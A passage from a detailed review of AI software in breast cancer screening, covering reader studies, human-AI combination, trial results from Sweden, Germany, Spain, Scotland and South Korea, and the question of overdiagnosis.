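| Radiologists as first readers, average | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| Final decision, program first | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Final decision, radiologist first | 90.7% | 83.6% |

The final decisions were worse on both measures when the program read first. The second readers dismissed many of its false alarms, but not enough to make up for its lower specificity. In an ordinary screening population, the reweighted recall rate would be 20.8% with the program first and 16.8% with a radiologist first. Both rates are several times what a European programme would accept, partly because the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

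Yet Sossavi and colleagues also found that, after accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the program had read first. They conclude that radiologists scrutinise a machine's opinion more closely than a colleague's. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't account for how hard the errors were to catch. Two experts reviewed the program's 304 false marks and found nothing visible in 23 and large, harmless calcifications in 33. Second readers corrected 63% of the false marks on large calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. The program may have been easier to correct because more of its mistakes were obvious.

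The second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks on cancers, all made by the program rather than by a radiologist. If about half the readings of cancers started with the program, those 13 dismissals lowered sensitivity by about seven points, more than the gap between the two arrangements.

Distrust of machines can't be the full explanation, because in six of the 13 cases the second reader did not know that the mark came from a program. Most of these tumours were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm, so they may have been hard to recognise. The program's many false marks may also have made its correct ones less convincing, whether or not the reader knew their source. At least one of the study's authors is affiliated with Hera-MI, the company that makes the program, although the main result does not favour the program.

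The tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right is often called algorithmic aversion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, lists it alongside automation bias. The same group of radiologists can show both, dismissing correct marks on subtle tumours and becoming less vigilant when there are no marks.

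### Do people and AI do better together in general?

Experiments in other fields suggest that people working with AI often do worse than a good formula for combining their separate judgments would. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone did better than AI alone, and to do worse than AI alone when AI did better. It also did worse on tasks that involved making decisions than on tasks that involved creating something.

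This fits the Australian simulation, in which a weak reader who sometimes deferred to stronger software improved but still did worse than the software alone. It may also explain why software helps some radiologists more than others. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an opinion article by Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, describes a July 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists.

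The closest evidence on how doctors weigh a probability from AI comes from chest X-rays. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists an AI's predictions for some patients and the clinical history for others. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not reliably do so. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the two as independent evidence when they overlapped, an error that Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. Agarwal's team concluded that, unless training or design can correct these errors, it is usually better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have a radiologist read it with the AI's help. Dividing cases this way is similar to decision referral in mammography.

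The effect is probably a different size in screening mammography. A chest X-ray can show many conditions, and a patient's history often changes the diagnosis, while a screening reader looks for signs of one disease in women who mostly have no symptoms. The mistakes in weighing evidence seem more likely to carry over, because they aren't specific to lungs.

Sánchez hypothesises that AI helps doctors with some tasks and not others because some of its outputs are easier to check. In a randomised trial of colonoscopy on 685 patients, software that marked possible growths on the video raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor can check such a mark by looking at the spot. In a trial with 50 doctors working through written cases, access to the GPT-4 chatbot barely changed their scores (76% with it, 74% without), although the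 chatbot alone scored 92%. Checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Mammography seems to support only half of the hypothesis, because marks are easy to check there too, but checking that the software was right to leave a mammogram unmarked means reading the whole mammogram.

### Which safeguards have been shown to help?

The best direct evidence is for telling second readers whether a person or a program made the marks. In Strasbourg, they corrected an error by the first reader in 19.1% of readings when they knew this and in 13.6% when they did not. Assignment was random, so the difference is unlikely to come from the cases. But knowing the source did not stop them from dismissing cancers, as seven of the 13 dismissals happened when they knew it.

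In theory, the order of reading matters because a radiologist who decides before seeing the AI's marks gives an opinion that the software has not influenced, as a formula requires. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, note that readers in the Swedish MASAI trial looked at each mammogram first without marks and then with them. The trial did not compare this order with any other, so its results can't show that the order helped. Reading first also doesn't remove the software's influence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI's result. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Recording the first opinion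 would still be useful, because a clinic could then measure its own *a* and *b* by comparing each radiologist's decisions before and after the marks appeared.

There is less evidence on how to display the AI's result. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggests showing how confident the software is, but the systems in both eye-tracking studies already scored each suspicious region, and the two studies' results differ in direction. Heat maps, which colour the areas that influenced the software, are not clearly a safeguard either. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists followed the invented system's wrong suggestions even though it had a heat map.

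AuntMinnie quotes the eye-tracking team's advice to choose thresholds that leave fewer cancers unmarked, since readers can dismiss false marks, but to avoid adding marks. For any given algorithm these aims conflict, because a lower threshold produces more marks, both correct and false, as the old detection software did with its very low threshold. In the team's study, readers took a median of 25 seconds over a mammogram with no marks and 34 seconds over one with four or more.

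Training has yet to show a benefit. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received chatbot advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The course did not prevent this harm, though it may have reduced it, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The Strasbourg second readers had also practised on ten cases and read a summary of the program's common failures before they dismissed the 13 cancers.

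## What have trials in working screening programmes shown?

In working screening programmes, AI has usually increased the number of cancers found, often with little change in recalls, and some designs have nearly halved the number of readings. It is harder to tell how many of the additional cancers were worth finding. The evidence comes from prospective studies, in which researchers run the software on mammograms as women attend screening, so its flags can lead to recalls and diagnoses.

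These studies tested workflows in which the software replaced a reader, decided how many people read a mammogram, or alerted a radiologist. None used a merging formula such as CEM+R, and nobody can credit their gains to one, because the results also depend on consensus meetings, the display, and how readers reacted. The workflows differ so much that their average result means little. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, pools three of the studies and finds a detection rate 13% higher with AI, but advises against using the figure.

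### One radiologist and AI instead of two radiologists

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report on ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women at one Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and Lunit's software read every mammogram, and neither radiologist saw the other's opinion or the software's. If any of the three flagged a woman, even if only the software did, two radiologists discussed her in a consensus meeting, where they could see the software's score and marks, and decided whether to recall her.

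Since every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

| | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Subtracting one row from another shows what each reader contributed. The software alone flagged 1,898 women, of whom the meeting recalled 87, and 19 of those recalled had cancer. The second radiologist alone flagged 1,030 women, of whom the meeting recalled 160, and 8 of those recalled had cancer. Replacing the second radiologist with the software therefore detected 11 more cancers overall, with 73 fewer recalls.

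Of the women recalled on the software's flag alone, 22% had cancer, compared with 5% of those recalled on the second radiologist's flag alone. The meeting's stricter treatment of the software's flags may explain some of the difference, as it upheld 5% of the software's lone flags and 16% of the radiologist's. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists in the meeting leaned towards dismissing the software's flags because they knew that two colleagues had already passed the mammogram. If so, only the most convincing cases got through. The study can't show how many cancers the meeting dismissed. In a programme with one radiologist and AI, only one colleague would have passed the mammogram, so the meeting might uphold more of the software's flags.

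The net gain of 11 cancers is an increase of 4% (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). The study was formally designed to show only that the new arrangement would not find more than 15% fewer cancers than two radiologists. That margin was based on the gap between the least and the most sensitive quarter of radiologists in earlier research.

Replacing one radiologist with AI would save 100,000 readings for every 100,000 women screened and add 1,562 consensus discussions. If a discussion takes as long as five readings, the total workload would fall by about 39%.

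The "AI alone" row still involves radiologists, who would discuss the one woman in 18 whom the software flagged. No doctor would read the other mammograms.

The team chose Lunit's software because it had done best in their 2020 comparison of three products on Karolinska mammograms. This was apparently the comparison by Salim and colleagues, which did not name the products. The study covered one hospital and one make of X-ray machine, and excluded women with implants or a previous breast cancer. At UCLA, the DREAM hybrid did worst in women with a previous breast cancer. Interval cancers also can't be compared between the combinations, because no woman's mammograms were read by only one radiologist and the software.

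### A randomised trial of triage

The Swedish MASAI trial can make that comparison, because it assigned women to one kind of screening or the other at random. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give its final results. Women in the control group had ordinary double reading. In the other group, the Transpara software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and the score determined what happened next. As Sossavi and colleagues describe the procedure:

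- For scores of 1 to 7, one radiologist read the mammogram without seeing any marks.
- For scores of 8 and 9, one radiologist read it and could see the software's marks.
- For a score of 10, two radiologists read it and could see the marks.
- If the score was in the top 1%, the radiologists recalled the woman unless the flag was an obvious false alarm.

The arbitrators in Google's London study were free to dismiss any flag, as is usual, but under MASAI's rule for the top 1%, a radiologist needed a clear reason to dismiss one.

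| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Detection rose by 29%, from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and readings fell by 44%. Under the trial's design, about 90% of mammograms had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, so radiologists made about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2.

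Many summaries cite a smaller, 20% rise in detection from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. As Sánchez notes, that rise was not statistically significant.

The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result only just meets that target. News reports still called the difference a reduction, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) put the 12% figure in its opening sentence.

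The AI group also had fewer dangerous interval cancers: 75 invasive cancers compared with 89, 38 large or locally advanced ones compared with 48, and 43 that were not luminal A (the subtype that usually grows most slowly) compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues report these counts without testing the differences statistically. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 43 against 59 about one time in nine.

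Detection rose even though there were fewer readings, but the trial can't show which part of the workflow explains this, because the same group had the marks, the concentration of double reading on the riskiest tenth of women, and the near-automatic recall of the top 1%. The trial also used one AI product, one make of X-ray machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and it didn't record race or ethnicity.

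Results from Denmark were in the same direction. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while recalls fell by about a fifth and reading workload by a third. But this compares two periods, so other changes between them could have contributed.

### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the largest study, PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites and had no random assignment. The 119 radiologists could open any mammogram either in their usual software or in a viewer from the company Vara. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and the AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of them used Vara's viewer.

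Vara's viewer used the decision-referral design that Leibig and colleagues had proposed for clinics. It tagged more than half of all mammograms as "normal" in the worklist before anyone had read them. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, the viewer showed an alert with the suspicious area marked.

The tags caused a problem that the researchers had not foreseen. Some radiologists read the "normal" mammograms in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because consensus meetings went more smoothly if everyone had made their notes in the same program. The switch moved cancers out of the AI group, so if a pair of radiologists did this consistently, AI would seem to find fewer cancers even if it had no effect on their reading.

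To correct for this, the researchers estimated for each mammogram the probability *e* that somebody would read it with AI, given who the two radiologists were and whether it had the "normal" tag. They then gave each mammogram a weight:

- weight of a mammogram read with AI = 1 − *e*
- weight of a mammogram read without AI = *e*

If a pair of radiologists used AI for 95% of their mammograms tagged "normal", each one they read with AI gets a weight of 0.05 and each one they read without it gets a weight of 0.95. After weighting, both groups have the same mix of radiologists and tags, and the result depends mostly on radiologists who read mammograms both with and without AI.

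| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection and turns a 16% rise in recalls into a slight fall, so the main result depends heavily on whether the model used for the adjustment is right. The result held up when the researchers varied the model and added other factors, such as age and breast density. They also ran the analysis on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect and found a difference of 0.8%. But the confidence interval for that difference runs from −9.9% to +11.6%, so the check can't rule out a bias of about ten points, more than half of the reported gain.

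The model also accounts only for whether a mammogram had the "normal" tag. Radiologists may have moved the most worrying untagged mammograms to their usual software, which would make AI look worse than it is. Or they may have opened Vara's viewer when in doubt, which would make AI look better than it is.

Counting the cancers found after alerts gives some idea of the true gain. The alert appeared 2,233 times, radiologists changed their minds 1,077 times, and these changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The paper treats all 204 as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them. So the alerts probably added less than 0.8 per 1,000, while the adjusted gain is 1.0. The confidence interval for the adjusted gain runs from 0.3 to 1.7, so the two are compatible. But the count suggests that the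 true gain is in the lower half of that range, unless the "normal" tags helped radiologists find cancers in the remaining mammograms, which is possible if they gave those more attention.

PRAIM did not measure whether AI reduced radiologists' workload. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others, but easy mammograms presumably take less time even without AI, and the researchers could not time readings without it. They calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged "normal", readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while the gain in detection would have been almost the same, at 16.7%.

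### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

Esperanza Elías-Cabot's team in Córdoba, Spain, tested that idea prospectively in the AITIC trial. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports the results for 31,301 women, whose mammograms were assessed under two strategies in parallel. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI strategy, mammograms that Transpara classed as low risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

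| | All women | Digital mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' workload | −63.6% | −62.1% | −65.5% |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | +1.0 (6.3 to 7.3) | +1.6 | stable |
| Recall rate, percentage points | +0.7 (4.8% to 5.5%) | +1.3 | stable |

Allegretto reported these increases as about 15% in both detection and recalls. The trial failed to show that the AI strategy kept the increase in recalls within its set margin, but the news report states the opposite. With standard mammography, the AI strategy led to 13 more recalls and 1.6 more cancers detected per 1,000 women, or about seven needless recalls for each extra cancer. In the Dutch study, adding a human second reader led to about as many needless recalls for each extra cancer.

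With tomosynthesis, the AI strategy found no more cancers than double reading, but it did reduce radiologists' workload. Radiologists may miss fewer cancers with tomosynthesis, leaving fewer for the software to find, or the software may perform worse on these images. The tomosynthesis group probably included only about 100 cancers, too few to rule out a modest gain. The result matters most for the United States, where most radiologists now use tomosynthesis.

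### AI as an extra reader

A programme that aims only to find more cancers can keep both radiologists and add the software. Four prospective studies have done this. One arrangement in ScreenTrustCAD combined two radiologists with AI. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes a workflow in Hungary in which radiologists looked again at the mammograms of women whom the software had flagged but double reading had cleared. The GEMINI study did the same in Aberdeen, Scotland. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), the software sent every mammogram with the highest Transpara score to the consensus conference of a German screening unit.

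| | Women | Extra reviews | Extra recalls | Extra cancers | Needless recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 25,065 | 2,210 | 70 | 24 | 2 |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Stockholm | 55,581 | 1,898 | 87 | 19 | 4 |
| GEMINI, Aberdeen | 10,889 | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 4 |
| German third-reader study | 15,356 | 861 | 149 | 10 | 14 |

Detection rose by 7% to 10% in all four studies, and in each, about one extra review in a hundred led to a cancer diagnosis. Recall rates varied far more. The German conference recalled 17% of the women flagged only by the software, while the other three groups of reviewers recalled 3% to 5%. The number of extra recalls for each extra cancer found therefore seems to depend at least as much on the reviewers as on the software. Stricter reviewers may also have dismissed more real cancers, but none of the studies yet has enough follow-up to show whether they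 did.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the GEMINI paper, also records why the Aberdeen reviewers dismissed flags. In 54% of cases the earlier mammograms showed no notable change, and in another 30% the marked area looked benign. Reviewers took 30 seconds or less in 63% of reviews, and still found 3 of the 11 cancers in those quick reviews. Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration, so a human reader had noticed something before the software flagged them.

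An extra reader adds work, about 6% in Aberdeen. To offset this, the GEMINI team simulated also using the software to replace the second radiologist whenever it agrees with the first that a woman needs no recall. Together, the two uses would have raised detection by 10.4%, left recalls about level and cut readings by 31%, or by 19% if three people settled each arbitration. These combined results are simulated, and only the 11 extra cancers were found in live use.

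In the Aberdeen study, a coding error in an old computer system kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the software, which also failed to process about one in ten of the mammograms it received. The gain across all the women who attend would therefore be smaller than 10.4%.

In the German study, the software and the radiologists tended to miss different types of cancer. Nine of the ten cancers that only the software flagged were invasive, and all nine had a luminal-A-like profile. Four of these were lobular cancers, which often spread through the breast without forming a clear mass. The software caught 13 of the 14 purely lobular cancers in the study, while the average radiologist caught 7. But it missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, and four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type. It caught 8 of the 12 triple-negative cancers in the study, while the average radiologist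 caught about 10. These numbers are small and the difference in triple-negative cancers could be chance, but they are a reason to keep a radiologist involved.

### Does AI help a radiologist who reads alone?

The DREAM study predicted a gain for single reading, yet almost all the prospective evidence comes from countries with double reading. The main exception is AI-STREAM, from South Korea's national programme. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results for 24,543 women. According to Springer Nature Communities' *The AI-STREAM Study*, the same breast radiologist read each mammogram first without AI and then with it. The software marked areas that scored 10 or more, and the radiologist decided whether to recall. General radiologists also read the mammograms both ways, but only in a simulation.

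| | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Breast radiologists alone | 123 | 1,100 |
| Breast radiologists with AI | 140 | 1,113 |
| General radiologists alone | 95 | 1,548 |
| General radiologists with AI | 120 | 1,690 |
| AI alone | 128 | 1,535 |

The breast radiologists and AI complemented each other in a working screening programme. With AI, the radiologists found 17 more cancers than without it and recalled only 13 more women, so false alarms fell slightly. They also did better than the software alone, which recalled over 400 more women and found 12 fewer cancers, though the difference in cancers could be due to chance.

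With AI, the general radiologists found 25 more cancers, with nearly five more unnecessary recalls for each. But they still recalled more women than the software did alone and found no more cancers. The contrast between the general and breast radiologists fits the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found in other fields, since only the breast radiologists outperformed the software when reading without it.

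The design probably makes the AI look somewhat better than it is. Radiologists always read with AI on a second look, which may find something even without help. They may also take less care on the first look if they know the software's marks are coming. The study is also much better at counting the cancers that AI added than those it caused radiologists to drop. If a radiologist wanted to recall a woman but decided against it because the software had marked nothing, she would usually have had no further tests, and her cancer would be missing from the count without AI as well as the count with it. The harm in the English eye-tracking experiment appeared in this kind of case.

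It is also unclear how far the result applies to American clinics. The Korean radiologists recalled 4.5% of women, about half the American rate, and the AITIC trial found no gain in detection with tomosynthesis.

PRISM, an American randomised trial, should give a better answer. According to UC Davis Health (2025), it has $16 million from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute and will include hundreds of thousands of mammograms. It will test whether AI helps radiologists read more accurately and reduces needless recalls. UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence* announced that the Los Angeles and Davis campuses of the University of California would lead it jointly, and in 2026 UCLA Health described it as a study across six institutions. Hannah Milch, one of its leaders, cites the rapid adoption of the old computer-aided detection software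 as a warning.

Britain plans a trial of similar size for its own double-reading system. The government announced the trial, EDITH, in February 2025, with £11 million of funding and a target of almost 700,000 women at 30 sites.

### Are the additional cancers worth finding?

An additional cancer found at screening might otherwise have caused symptoms within a year or two, been caught in time at the next screen, or never troubled the woman at all. Finding a cancer of the last kind is called overdiagnosis, and it harms her because she has surgery and perhaps radiotherapy she didn't need. Doctors can't tell from a biopsy which cancers are overdiagnosed, so they treat nearly every cancer found.

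Ductal carcinoma in situ is the usual concern when screening finds additional cancers, since many of these cancers would never spread beyond the milk ducts. The table shows how many of the additional cancers in each study were invasive. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* gives the figures for MASAI's interim analysis.

| | Additional cancers | Of which invasive | Invasive share without AI |
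|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaces a reader | 11 | 5 | 78% |
| MASAI, first 80,033 women | 41 | 19 | 81% |
| PRAIM, adjusted, per 1,000 women | 1.0 | 0.4 | 84% |
| AI-STREAM | 17 | 11 | 67% |
| GEMINI | 11 | 7 | 78% |
| German third-reader study | 10 | 9 | 86% |

In five of the six studies, the additional cancers were less often invasive than those found without AI. The numbers are small, and most are differences between two totals, which makes them noisier. In situ cancers also vary in how likely they are to become invasive, and three of the four in GEMINI were high-grade, the most likely kind. But PRAIM, the largest study, found 68% more in situ cancers with AI and only 8% more invasive ones, and the rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance.

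An expert panel takes a more favourable view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. It notes that most of MASAI's additional cancers after full enrolment were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and it interprets this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is reasonable, since screening is meant to find small invasive tumours. But slow-growing cancers also tend to be small and confined to the breast when screening finds them, and an older woman may die of something else before such a tumour matters. Among invasive ductal cancers of known subtype in AI-STREAM, the software added 8 luminal A cancers and none of any other subtype. The number of cancers that had reached the lymph nodes was 14 both with and without AI.

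The number of interval cancers is a better test of AI than the number of cancers detected, because overdiagnosed cancers never cause symptoms, so detecting them can't prevent interval cancers. In MASAI, AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, and 11 fewer women had an interval cancer in the next two years. So most of the 76 would not have been diagnosed in that time. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, about 33 fewer interval cancers, more than half of the additional cancers would have gone undiagnosed for at least two years.

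This also affects how to read the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%. If all 76 additional cancers had been harmless and interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4% (338 of 431). More than two thirds of the improvement would have appeared even if AI had only added overdiagnosis. Nobody believes this extreme assumption, but we can't rule it out from sensitivity alone.

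Later screening rounds could show whether AI is finding cancers earlier or finding harmless tumours that would never have been diagnosed without screening. After two years, 420 women in the AI group in MASAI had been diagnosed, compared with 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of tumours, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If AI found cancers earlier, the control group will catch up as its cancers surface, but a gap due to overdiagnosis will persist. This comparison works only if neither group has AI at the next screen. Otherwise the software would find the harmless tumours in the control group too, and the gap would close even if it was due to overdiagnosis.

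No trial has measured whether AI reduces deaths from breast cancer, and none of these trials is nearly large enough to do so. Even a change in the interval cancer rate is hard to detect. If AI lowers the rate by 12%, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this, and the two groups together would exceed EDITH's planned total. Estimates of lives saved therefore come from models such as the British one. That model assumes that the extra cancers AI finds are no more likely to be harmless than other cancers, but the high share of in situ cancers among them casts doubt on this.
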